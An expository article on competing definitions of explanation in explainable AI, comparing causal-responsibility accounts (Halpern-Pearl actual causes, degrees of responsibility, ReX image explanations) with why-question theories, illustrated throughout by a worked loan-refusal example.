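# Competing definitions of explainability in AI: causal responsibility, answers to why-questions, justification and introspection

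## What the short definitions say, and a loan refusal to test them on

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It began several decades ago with expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules and could print the rules they had applied. The field revived when machine learning produced systems whose inner workings nobody had written and few people could understand. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, counted publications and found that interest spread among researchers only from 2017.

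In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) drew on a survey of more than 250 social science publications and complained that most XAI researchers rely on their own intuition of what a good explanation looks like. Those who do cite a definition often cite a single sentence. These one-sentence definitions come from different debates, some decades older than the systems in question, and under different definitions, different things can count as the explanation of the same decision.

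### Explanandum, explanans and the deductive model

The *explanandum* is the fact, event or decision that calls for explanation. The *explanans* is what someone offers to explain it. Philosophers of science took up both words from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who in 1948 applied them to sentences. Their explanandum is a sentence that describes the phenomenon, and their explanans is a set of other sentences that accounts for it. XAI authors use the words more loosely. For Miller, the explanandum is the event itself, and the explanans is the few causes someone selects to explain it. He calls the person who receives the explanation the *explainee*.

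Hempel and Oppenheim gave an exact definition. On their deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means, roughly, "lawful"), an explanation is an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* lists the conditions: the explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, the sentences of the explanans must be true, at least one of them must state a law of nature, and the derivation must fail without that law. For example, deriving the position of Mars at some later time from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the present position and velocity of each explains why Mars is there. But if every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald, that generalisation doesn't explain why one member is bald, because it is true only by accident.

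The model was attractive because it tied explanation to understanding. Anyone given the argument can see that the event was bound to happen. Another attraction was that it let Hempel avoid relying on the notion of a cause. Like other empiricists of his time, he distrusted causation unless someone could restate it as observable regularities, and a deduction from laws seemed to do that.

The trouble is that deductions run in both directions. Let *h* be the height of a flagpole, θ the angle of the sun above the horizon and *s* the length of the shadow on level ground. Light travels in straight lines, so

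*s* = *h* / tan θ

and from the height and the angle one can derive the length of the shadow. This looks like a perfectly good explanation of the shadow. Now rearrange the equation to *h* = *s* tan θ and derive the height from the shadow. The premises are still true, the law is still there and the derivation still needs it. Every condition holds, and yet the pole does not have its height because of its shadow. Somebody built it that high.

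An argument can also qualify as an explanation even if one of its premises is irrelevant. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave the example of John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who regularly takes them becomes pregnant, so Jones does not become pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills do not explain its conclusion, because Jones would not become pregnant without them either.

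The bad derivations seem to fail because they don't cite causes, since the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. Defenders of the deductive model reasonably objected that this doesn't help without an account of causation that doesn't take the notion for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to respond. One is to keep deducibility as a necessary condition and add something that supplies the missing direction. The other is to conclude that the model was wrong about the point of explaining. In his 1978 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association's Pacific Division, Salmon compared an inferential concept of explanation, after Hempel, with a causal one, after Michael Scriven, and tried to bring out the intuitions behind each.

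The backward derivation of the flagpole's height is a good answer when a surveyor reports that the pole is ten metres high and a colleague asks how she knows. She should cite the shadow and the angle. But these do not answer the question of why the pole is ten metres high. A model of explanation that consists only of sentences and logical relations cannot represent this difference. The flagpole therefore gave some support both to people who wanted to define explanation by its causes and to people who wanted to define it by the question it answers.

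### The short definitions

Miller quotes John and Susan Josephson's definition: "An explanation is an assignment of causal responsibility." The Josephsons worked on abduction, which is reasoning from findings to the hypothesis that best explains them. Their standard example is a doctor who finds an enlarged liver and considers a tumour. Legg (1996), in *Review of “Abductive Inference”*, reports that their laboratory at Ohio State University wrote programs that reason this way to identify red-cell antibodies in the blood of patients about to receive a transfusion. She also gives their general schema: there are some data, a hypothesis would explain the data if it were true, no other hypothesis explains them as well, and therefore the hypothesis is probably true. The schema's premises use the word "explain" without defining it, and the definition in terms of causal responsibility supplies the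 meaning. That definition does not specify how much responsibility each of several causes has, though later authors proposed a numerical measure.

The philosopher David Lewis asked less of an explanation when he wrote, "To explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". He described explaining as an act in which someone with such information tries to convey it to someone else. The philosopher Peter Railton made a related proposal, that an explanation is whatever reduces our uncertainty about an ideal text containing the complete causal and lawful story of an event. Railton recognised that, by this definition, saying that the ideal text for a radioactive decay is more than a hundred English words long counts as explaining the decay. Lewis's definition may not have quite that consequence, but it leaves open which parts of a causal history are worth mentioning.

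Miller himself adopts a third definition, from a tradition in which several philosophers stand: an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Following Sylvain Bromberger, he takes a why-question to be a yes-or-no question with "why" in front of it. "Did the bank refuse the loan?" becomes "Why did the bank refuse the loan?", and the second question presupposes that the answer to the first is yes. The presupposition is the explanandum and the answer is the explanans. (Most authors in this tradition add that the question also contains a foil, an alternative that did not happen, whether or not the questioner mentions it.)

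The last two terms, *justification* and *introspection*, come from AI research. For Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton, a justification is an account of why a decision is good, and it need not describe how the decision was reached. Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues, who built a program that writes sentences about pictures of birds, similarly distinguished justification from introspection, an account of how the system arrived at its output.

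This last pair fits poorly with the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in ordinary English we speak of explaining a decision when we mean justifying it, but that philosophers' models of explanation were never meant to cover this use. They were about why things happen. XAI researchers who pair a philosopher's definition with justification therefore bring back a sense of the word that the philosopher had deliberately excluded.

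### Process, product and exchange

Some of the disagreement arises because the word "explanation" refers to several things. Miller distinguishes these, building on the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's remark that explanation is both a process and a product.

"Explanation" can refer to a cognitive process, a product or a social process. In the cognitive process, someone works out the causes of the explanandum and selects a few of them. The product is the resulting explanation. In the social process, the explainer passes knowledge to the explainee until the explainee has enough to understand the causes. The Josephsons' slogan fits the cognitive process best, since a diagnostician can assign responsibility without telling anyone. The why-question definition describes the product, and Miller introduces it under that heading. Lewis's formula describes the content of the product, while his remark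 about conveying information describes the social process.

According to Miller, a program that extracts and displays a causal chain has done causal attribution but has not necessarily explained anything, because a lay user may be unable to make sense of the chain however the program presents it. Miller thinks much existing XAI work stops at this stage, which is often the easiest part of the problem.

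Philosophers disagree about whether the exchange belongs in the *definition* of explanation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) criticises James Woodward's influential causal theory on this point. Woodward holds that the context of a conversation helps to settle which contrast the questioner has in mind, but that once this is settled, the quality of the explanation does not depend on who is talking to whom. A good explanation can therefore leave its explainee baffled on Woodward's view, whereas on Miller's view such bafflement means that at least one of the three parts has gone wrong.

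### Explainability and interpretability

The related nouns are less clearly defined. Miller treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms and, following Biran and Cotton, defines both as how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Explanation is then one way to give an observer that understanding. Another is to design a system whose decisions are easy to follow without commentary.

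*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes explainability from interpretability. It calls a system interpretable if its internals can be described simply enough for people to understand. An explainable system must also be able to defend its actions, answer relevant questions and withstand an audit. Explainable models are therefore only some of the interpretable ones.

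Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also distinguish interpretability from explainability, but in a different way. Interpretability is a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer. Explainability is active and covers anything the model does to clarify how it works. They define explainability relative to an audience, so the same output might explain a model to an engineer but not to a customer. Their usage is inconsistent, since the glossary a few lines later defines interpretability as an "ability to explain", which sounds active. They concede that the field has no common understanding of either term, so readers have to check what each paper means by "explainable".

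### Faithful and plausible

However these terms are defined, an explanation can be good in two ways. It is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the system reached its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other.

ResNet, a widely used program for classifying images, performs about ten billion arithmetic operations on a single picture, using about fifty million learned parameters. A printout of all those operations would be completely faithful, but no one would learn anything from it. Gilpin and colleagues describe this problem as a tension between interpretability and completeness, where an explanation is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They recommend judging a method along the whole trade-off curve rather than at one convenient point.

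The opposite failure is more dangerous because it can be mistaken for success. Gilpin and colleagues, citing Bernease Herman, warn that researchers who measure explanations by asking people whether they like them will favour simple ones, and may end up with persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. They consider it fundamentally unethical to raise people's trust with a simplified description whose limits those people cannot grasp. Miller takes a more relaxed view in a paper published the same year, and a builder cannot follow both papers on this question. He notes that an explainer and an explainee may have different goals, and allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the aim is to get someone to act in some positive way.

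Faithfulness is harder to check than its definition suggests. One common approach is to fit a simpler model, or proxy, to the system. LIME, for example, varies an input slightly, records how the system's output changes, and fits a linear model to the results around that input. Researchers can then score the proxy by how closely its outputs match the system's. This score is useful, but it can't establish that the proxy works the way the system does, because two programs can produce the same output for every input and still work differently inside.

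### The loan refusal

That possibility, and most of the other difficulties so far, fit into a very small example. A lender's program decides on applications by looking at up to three yes-or-no facts. *L* means that the applicant has a low income, *S* that the applicant has a short credit history, and *D* that the applicant has defaulted on an earlier loan. The program refuses the loan (*R*) according to the rule

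*R* = (*L* and *S*) or *D*

The lender refuses an application if the applicant has a prior default, or has both a low income and a short history. Five of the eight possible combinations of these three facts lead to refusal.

One applicant has a low income (*L*), a short history (*S*) and a default (*D*). The program checks "*L* and *S*" first, finds that both hold, and refuses the loan without reading *D*.

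No single improvement would have helped this applicant. If the applicant's income had been higher, the program would have gone on to read *D* and refused anyway. A clean record would have made no difference, because the program refused at the first step, before reading *D*. Miller includes this pattern, called "pre-emptive", among the types of causal chain distinguished by the psychologist Denis Hilton and colleagues. In his example, his remote control would have unlocked a car door if his wife had not already unlocked it with the key. Similarly, the default would have caused the refusal if the low income had not already done so.

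The rule also does not fix the order of the checks. Another programmer could have put *D* first. That program would give the same verdict as the first on all eight combinations, so a proxy test that compares outputs would give it a perfect score. But for this applicant, it would read the default and never check the income. Someone who knows only the formula can therefore predict every decision the lender's program will make without knowing which checks it ran for this applicant.

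The deductive model fails in this case. The rule is not a law of nature, but it can be treated as one here because it holds for every application the program handles. The refusal follows from the rule together with the low income and short history, and also from the rule together with the default. Both arguments are sound and need the rule, so both count as explanations under the model, which provides no way to tell which one matches what the program did. The case also has a counterpart to the flagpole example. Suppose the program refused a second applicant who has never defaulted. One can deduce from the rule, the refusal and the clean record that this applicant has a low income, but the refusal is only good evidence of the low income and does not explain it.

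The first applicant writes to the lender and asks, "Why was I refused?" The explanandum is the refusal and the explainee is the applicant, but the explanans is missing. The lender could cite the low income and the short history, or the default, or all three, or it could enclose the rule. Any of these replies could be entirely true.

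## Explanation as the assignment of causal responsibility

Under the first short definition, the applicant wants the lender to find out what was responsible for the refusal. Miller quotes the Josephsons' definition at the start of a subsection without discussing it, but it suits their work on diagnosis. Diagnosticians start with something that has gone wrong, consider several parts that could be at fault, and have an explanation once they can identify the responsible part.

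Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, works through a circuit with two gates. An AND gate takes inputs *a* and *b*. An OR gate takes the result and a third input, *c*. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1 the circuit should output 1, and it outputs 0. If both gates work, this is impossible. Give up the assumption that the OR gate works and the contradiction goes away. Give up only the assumption about the AND gate and the contradiction stays, since *c* alone should have been enough to produce a 1. So the OR gate is responsible. (Unlike the Josephsons' abduction, this method looks for assumptions to withdraw, but both end by naming a part.)

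The loan program, though, worked as its programmer intended. According to Bertossi, in diagnosis people ask which part of the system failed, whereas in explainable AI they usually assume the system works and ask which part of the *input* determined the output. The inputs that could be responsible here are the low income, the short history and the default.

Lewis's definition is easier to satisfy. The causal history of the refusal includes the low income, the short credit record, the programmer's choice of rule and the electricity that kept the computer running. On Lewis's view, a lender who mentions any of these has told the applicant something explanatory, and doesn't have to weigh one cause against another. The default seems to have no place in this history, because the program never read it.

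Woodward's causal theory instead requires an explanation to let people answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions, which ask how the thing being explained would have changed if the factors cited in the explanation had been different. In 2022 the philosopher Stefan Buijsman applied this account to AI, treating the explanation of an output as a generalisation about what happens in other cases. By this standard the rule *R* = (*L* and *S*) or *D* is an excellent explanation, because it lets people answer every what-if question about the three facts. But the rule is equally true of the other program, which checks the default first. Telling the programs apart also requires what-if questions about their inner steps, and therefore a model in which those steps are variables.

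### Structural models and actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, published a definition of *actual cause* based on such models in 2001 and corrected it in 2005. Halpern changed it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome. For example, the claim that David's thirty years of smoking gave him lung cancer last year is about an actual cause, and it could be false even though smoking does tend to cause lung cancer.

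A structural model consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model set the values of the *exogenous* variables. The other variables are *endogenous*, and each has an equation that computes its value. The equations contain no loops, so the exogenous values, together called a *context*, determine all the others. To *intervene* on a variable is to replace its equation with a fixed value.

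Structural models solve the flagpole problem because each equation runs in one direction only. The equation for the shadow is *s* = *h* / tan θ, so intervening on the height changes the shadow. Intervening on the shadow, say by pointing a floodlight at the ground, doesn't change the height, because no equation computes the height from the shadow. The modeller supplies the direction of causation, and so has to know beforehand that poles cast shadows.

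The simplest test for an actual cause is the "but-for" test that lawyers use: *A* caused *B* if *B* would not have happened but for *A*. The test fails, for example, when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw fails the test, but most people would say that she broke the bottle.

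Halpern's 2015 definition has three conditions. *X* = *x*, where *X* may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of an outcome φ in a given context if:

- AC1: *X* = *x* and φ both actually hold.
- AC2: there is a set *W* of other variables, possibly empty, such that if *W* stays frozen at its actual values and *X* changes to some other value, φ no longer holds.
- AC3: no smaller part of *X* = *x* satisfies the first two conditions.

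AC3 excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing. AC2 is the main condition. When *W* is empty, it is the but-for test, and freezing variables extends it to cases like Suzy's. The model then needs two variables for the rocks' hitting the bottle as well as two for the throws. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, and Billy's rock hits if he throws *and Suzy's has not hit*. Billy's rock did not in fact hit. If that variable is frozen at its actual value and Suzy doesn't throw, nothing hits the bottle and it survives, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not, because if he doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still hits whichever variables are frozen.

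The 2001 and 2005 versions also allowed people to set the other variables to values they did not actually have, such as by supposing that Billy never threw. This let too many things count as causes, so both versions needed a further condition to exclude Billy's throw. Halpern proved that anything that is part of a cause under his new definition is a cause under the two older ones, and that all three agree about but-for causes. He wrote that he knew of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can hope to show is that a definition is useful.

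### The degree of responsibility

These conditions only sort events into causes and everything else. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern added a number, the *degree of responsibility*:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*)

where *k* is the least number of other changes that make the outcome depend on the cause. An event that is not a cause scores 0.

Their example is a vote among eleven people. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, any one of the six could have reversed the result, so *k* = 0 and each winning voter has responsibility 1. If the result is 11–0, five other people have to switch before one person's vote matters, so *k* = 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6. If it is 8–3, *k* = 2 and each winning voter has responsibility 1/3.

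The formula needs a small change under the 2015 definition, because no single ballot is an actual cause of an 11–0 result, but any six ballots together are. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding formula as 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|), where |*X*| is the number of variables in the cause and |*W*| is the number of frozen variables, for the smallest combination that works. With six ballots in the cause and none frozen, the result is again 1/6, if each ballot takes the score of the smallest cause to which it belongs.

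A responsibility score measures how near an event came to deciding the matter alone. The scores aren't shares of a total, and those of the six voters on the winning side of the close vote add up to 6. For diagnostic models like that of the circuit, Bertossi proves that the other changes needed to make a faulty part decisive are the other faults in a minimal diagnosis. A part therefore scores 1 if it could account for the failure alone, and 1/3 if the smallest minimal diagnosis that includes it has three faults.

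### Scoring the loan refusal

In a model containing only the applicant's low income (*L*), short history (*S*), default (*D*) and the decision, changing one fact never reverses the refusal. Changing the default together with either the income or the history does. Under the 2015 definition, these two pairs are the actual causes. Each pair has two members and requires no other variable to be held fixed, so *L*, *S* and *D* each score 1/2. The older versions give the same scores by testing whether the refusal depends on one fact after another has been changed. For example, if the default is removed, the refusal depends on the income.

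Now model the order of the checks. Let *T* mean that the first test succeeds, and *F* that the program finds a default:

*T* = *L* and *S*

*F* = *D* and not *T*

*R* = *T* or *F*

This has the same form as the story of the rocks. For this applicant *T* is true and *F* is false, because the program stopped before it reached the default. If *F* is frozen as false and the income is raised, the program approves the loan. The low income is therefore an actual cause, and its responsibility is 1/2 because one variable is changed and one is frozen. The short history has a responsibility of 1/2 for the same reason. The default has a responsibility of zero. Removing it has no effect while *T* is true, and once *F* is frozen, any set of changes that makes *T* false reverses the refusal without removing the default, so AC3 excludes it. The 2001 and 2005 versions also exclude it, for the same reason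 they exclude Billy.

| What the model contains | *L* | *S* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and decision only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income and history checked first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Default checked first | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The two programs make the same decision for every possible applicant, but the definition counts the default as a cause in only one of them. This is the right result for anyone who wants a faithful explanation, and it could not be derived from the rule alone. Oddly, the low income scores no higher in the program where the default is not a cause. Showing that the low income is a cause still requires holding one variable fixed, and the formula lowers the score as much for holding a variable fixed as for changing it.

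Miller's informal summary of the three conditions leaves out the variables that AC2 freezes. Someone who implemented the definition from that summary would find that no single change reverses the refusal, conclude that the income and the default together caused it, and tell the applicant about a default that the program never read.

### Responsibility maps for image classifiers

ReX, the tool that Chockler and colleagues built, explains an image classifier's output without looking inside the classifier. Its model has two layers. The first has a variable for each pixel, which is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked. The second is the output variable, which is 1 if the classifier still gives the label it gave the whole picture. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the original label when everything else is masked. A pixel's *sufficient responsibility* is 1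 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it.

Exact answers would take far too long to compute, so ReX approximates:

1. It divides the picture at random into four rectangles.
2. It runs the classifier on the fifteen combinations in which at least one rectangle is visible, and notes which ones keep the label.
3. It scores the rectangles. One that is enough by itself gets 1, and two that are only enough together get 1/2 each.
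4. It takes a successful combination (by default the smallest), divides its rectangles into four again and repeats the process. If two rectangles are needed together, it keeps one visible while it divides the other. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels or when all four score the same.
5. It does all this from twenty random starting divisions, spreads each rectangle's score evenly over its pixels, and combines the results into a map.
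6. It starts again from a fully masked picture and uncovers pixels in order of their score until the classifier gives the original label. The uncovered pixels are the explanation.

The final set is certain to be sufficient, because ReX has just tested it on the classifier, but it may still contain a few unnecessary pixels.

The published pseudocode for the third step doesn't quite fit the definition. For each rectangle, it counts how many others one must hide before hiding that one changes the label. If two rectangles are needed together, hiding either changes the label, so the pseudocode gives each a responsibility of 1, whereas the definition and the paper's worked example give 1/2. Like the election formula, the pseudocode measures how much of what actually happened would have to change, while the definition measures how much one would have to put back into a blank picture. Chockler and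 colleagues prove that their explanations are actual causes, but of the label's *absence* in the fully masked picture.

This makes a large difference in the loan example. The program would approve an application with no low income, short history or default. Adding the default alone is enough for a refusal, so *D* has a sufficient responsibility of 1. Low income and short history are enough only together, so each gets 1/2. The default therefore has the highest responsibility even though the program never read it, which a method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot detect.

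Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three image classifiers (ResNet50, ViT and ConvNext). They used three standard sets of pictures and made a fourth, "Photobombing", by pasting black patches onto pictures where this didn't change the label. None of the other tools looks for a minimal sufficient set, so the researchers applied ReX's last step to every tool's ranking of the pixels. The table gives the average size of the resulting explanations on ImageNet, as a percentage of the picture. Besides LIME, it includes Grad-CAM, which uses the classifier's inner layers, RISE, which covers parts of the picture at random, and KernelSHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the output.

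| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

ReX gave the smallest explanations on every classifier and picture set. On the Photobombing pictures with ResNet50, 97% of its explanation lay outside the black patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools. It took about six seconds per picture.

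ReX did not do best on every measure. One measure is how quickly the classifier's confidence rises as pixels are uncovered in ranked order. ReX had the best results on this with ResNet50, but LIME beat it with ViT on all four sets of pictures. On ECSSD, a set of complex pictures in which people have outlined the main object, either LIME or Grad-CAM put more of its explanation inside the outline than ReX did for each of the three classifiers. The paper's introduction gives an average explanation size of 3% to 5% of the picture, which is correct for two classifiers, but the averages for ViT range from 14% to 22%.

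Measuring explanations by size also favors ReX, since it looks for small sufficient sets. Chockler and colleagues did not ask people whether the explanations helped them understand anything. Their results support the narrower claim that a responsibility ranking is good at finding small parts of a picture that are enough to produce the label. A picture often has several such parts. ReX found four separate ones in a photograph of a starfish, so either the user or the tool still has to choose among them.

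### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

A small set of pixels that is sufficient for a classification on a blank background may not be sufficient when more of the image is visible. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a ladybug. With only a few pixels visible, ResNet50 classifies it as "ladybug". When a few more are uncovered (ten according to the caption, twenty according to the text), the classification changes to "eft", a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, it is "ladybug" again.

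They therefore distinguish several kinds of explanation. A *sufficient* explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when everything else is masked. A *necessary* one is a minimal set whose masking changes the label when everything else is visible. A *complete* one is a minimal set that meets both conditions, and it is *1-complete* if the classifier gives it the same confidence as the whole picture.

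These kinds of explanation differ in the loan example. If the model contains only the facts and the decision, the sufficient explanations are the default alone and the combination of low income and short history. The necessary explanations are the default combined with either the low income or the short history. These two combinations are also the actual causes of the refusal under the 2015 definition. Since each contains the default, both are also sufficient, and therefore complete. A truthful reply may cite the default alone, leave it out, or combine it with one other fact, depending on which kind of explanation the lender promises.

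Kelly and Chockler extended ReX to compute approximate versions of all these, and ran it on three classifiers (ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin) and three sets of pictures. On average, a sufficient explanation took up about 4% of the picture and a 1-complete one about 53%. When they used the rankings of LIME and Grad-CAM instead, 1-complete explanations took up 54% and 59%, so the causal ranking had little advantage here. In one picture of a washbasin, the sufficient explanation had a confidence of only 0.04, against 0.6 for the whole picture. A complete explanation had a confidence of 0.757, and ResNet50 labelled the rest of the picture "toilet seat". To bring the confidence down to 0.6, they had to add pixels until they had used 82% of the picture.

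The small patches that ReX highlights thus correctly show what is enough to produce the label. They don't explain the classifier's confidence, which seems to depend on much more of the image.

### Disputed variables, missing causes and blame

The verdict on the default changed when the list of variables changed, and critics can build stronger objections from this sensitivity. Suppose that two credit agencies report the default, and the program treats either report as enough for a refusal. If each report has its own variable, the refusal depends on the low income only after two other changes, so the income's score falls to 1/3 even though nothing about the applicant is different. Or suppose that the applicant defaulted because of the low income. If the model includes an equation for this, a higher income would have prevented the default as well, so the program would have approved the loan.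 The low income is then a but-for cause with a score of 1.

Bertossi accepts that the choice of variables depends on the application. This seems tolerable as long as the question is clear. A causal model of what the program did must put its tests in the right order, which can be checked against the code or a log, while a model of how the applicant's circumstances led to the refusal needs the link from income to default. The choice becomes a problem when a lender gives a score without saying which model it came from.

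For images, the same dispute concerns links between pixels. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, imagine two pixels where switching on the first switches off the second, which parallels the example of the rocks. They object that no current method takes such connections into account. Chockler and colleagues, defending ReX, reply that covering one pixel of a stored image never changes another, which is true of masking. They concede that this may not hold for models that are claimed to learn causes, such as those that first predict concepts and then use them to classify the image.

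Another objection is that some explanations cite no causes. Miller mentions explanations of what somebody meant by a remark, but sets them aside as outside his subject. The loan rule supplies a different example. We can fully explain why it refuses five of the eight possible combinations of facts by counting them: four contain a default, and a fifth has a low income and a short history but no default. "An assignment of causal responsibility" is therefore too narrow to define explanation in general, though it could still be a good definition for explanations of individual decisions.

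The word "responsibility" can also be mistaken for blame. The low income has responsibility 1/2, but that doesn't make the applicant half to blame. Chockler and Halpern's 2004 paper defines a person's degree of blame separately, roughly as the responsibility they could expect to have, given what they knew. In its example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have the same degree of blame, 1/10. Blame in this sense depends on knowledge, so it can apply to the people who chose the lender's rule but not to an income. The model doesn't include those people.

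### Explanation relative to what someone knows

Miller's objection that attribution is only part of explaining is more fundamental, because it would hold even if everyone agreed on the variables. People rarely want the complete cause of an event. The causes of a bouncing ball stopping go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why it stops by picking one or two causes that suit the listener and, Miller adds, the alternative the listener had in mind. The scores don't select causes this way. The low income and the short history each score 1/2, which gives the lender no reason to mention one before the other.

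Halpern and Pearl had a partial reply to this in 2005. They defined explanation separately from causation, and made it relative to what the explainee knows. For them an explanation is, roughly, a fact that the explainee isn't yet certain of, and that would be an actual cause of the explanandum if it were true, whatever else the explainee is unsure about. Halpern revised the definition in 2016, and Chockler and Halpern set out the revised version. Let *K* be a set of contexts, for instance all the situations that the explainee considers possible. Then *X* = *x* explains φ relative to *K* if:

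- in every context in *K* where *X* = *x* and φ both hold, at least one part of *X* = *x* belongs to an actual cause of φ;
- in every context in *K*, setting *X* to *x* is enough for φ;
- no smaller part of *X* = *x* satisfies these two conditions;
- *X* = *x* and φ hold together in at least one context in *K*.

Suppose there are three voters and one vote is enough to elect the candidate. Because of the words "at least one part" in the definition, the first voter's vote explains the victory by itself. Chockler and Halpern compare this definition with a version by Ramaravind Mothilal and colleagues, which requires some part of the explanation to be a whole actual cause in each context. When all three vote, only the three votes together are an actual cause, so that version accepts only the three votes together as an explanation. For a picture of a cat, it would reject "the ears and nose" and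 require an explanation to include every group of features that could have produced the label.

Suppose a clerk at the lender's office knows the program and its order of checks but has not seen the application. Her *K* contains all eight combinations of facts. "Low income and short history" is an explanation relative to what she knows, because the two facts together always lead to a refusal and, when they hold, are always among its actual causes. If she already knows that the applicant has a short history, only four combinations remain, and "low income" is an explanation by itself. The longer answer no longer qualifies, because part of it is superfluous. The definition therefore provides some of the selection that Miller asks for, based on what the explainee already knows.

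"The applicant has a default" is not an explanation for this clerk. A default always leads to a refusal, but the program doesn't read it when the applicant also has a low income and a short history. Chockler and Halpern call a fact that falls just short of an explanation a *partial explanation*, and they attach two probabilities to it. The first is the probability that the fact is part of an actual cause, given that both the fact and the outcome hold. The second is the probability that the fact is enough for the outcome. If all eight combinations are equally likely, these probabilities are 3/4 and 1 for the default.

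Unlike the clerk, the applicant who wrote to the lender presumably knows her own income, credit history and default, so none of these facts can give her the new information that Halpern and Pearl's definition requires. She doesn't know the rule or the order of the checks. Their fuller definition covers this case by allowing an explanation to include a statement about the causal model itself. The lender would have to tell her something like "we refuse anyone with a low income and a short history, and we check that first".

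So the definition addresses one of Miller's points, if someone can write down what the explainee knows, but it doesn't cover whether she can follow the answer. It also requires another choice that can change the verdict, namely which population to use. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a program that looks at brain scans and reports "no tumour". Tumours are so rare that, if *K* is the general population, almost any single pixel gets a high score as a partial explanation, because most scans with that pixel value have no tumour, and changing it together with some others would typically produce a scan with one. But one pixel is obviously a bad explanation of why a brain is healthy. They propose taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring values very close to 1. An explanation of "no tumour" then has to include pixels from all the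 places where a tumour would most likely be.

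## Explanation as an answer to a why-question

Halpern and Pearl's definition adjusts an explanation to what the explainee already knows, but not to what she expected to happen instead. The refused applicant may have expected an approval, a talk with a loan officer, or the same result as her neighbour. If an explanation is an answer to a why-question, as Miller proposes, these expectations matter because they are part of her question.

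### Presuppositions and two senses of "why"

On Bromberger's analysis, "Why was I refused?" presupposes that the lender refused the application. If the lender approved it but sent the wrong letter, no list of causes can answer the question, and the lender should correct the applicant's belief instead. A presupposition can also contain a complaint. "Why did you ignore my good record?" presupposes that the record is good and that the program ignored it, so a system that replies by listing causes in effect accepts both claims.

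The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". Miller repeats his example of planets and ball bearings. Physics and chemistry explain why planets are spherical, since planets aren't round for any purpose, but ball bearings are spherical because their designers had a reason to make them that way.

The applicant's question has both senses. The refusal came about because the program found a low income and a short history. As for what it was for, the lender presumably wants to avoid lending to people who won't repay. That aim belongs to the people who chose the rule, since the program has no aims. An applicant who suspects a mistake in her file needs to know how the refusal came about, while one who thinks the rule is unfair needs to know what the rule is for. (People also use "why" to ask for grounds for a belief, as the surveyor's colleague did, but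 that is a request for justification.)

### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, gave why-questions more structure in his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*. In his theory a why-question has three parts:

- the *topic*, which is the statement that the questioner wants explained;
- the *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that includes the topic;
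- the *relevance relation*, which determines what kind of consideration counts as an answer, such as physical causes or somebody's purposes.

An answer has the form "*P* in contrast to the rest of the class because *A*". This requires the topic *P* to be true, every other member of the contrast class to be false, and *A* to be true and stand in the relevance relation to *P* and its contrast class. Van Fraassen also graded answers, partly by how strongly they favour the topic over the alternatives, given what people already accept.

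Two people can use the same words to ask different questions. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel told the story of a journalist who asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything.

Miller makes the same point with the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The foil could be that she left the door closed, that she opened the window, or that Michael opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would have been a reason to do that too. It also doesn't explain why Michael didn't open the door instead.

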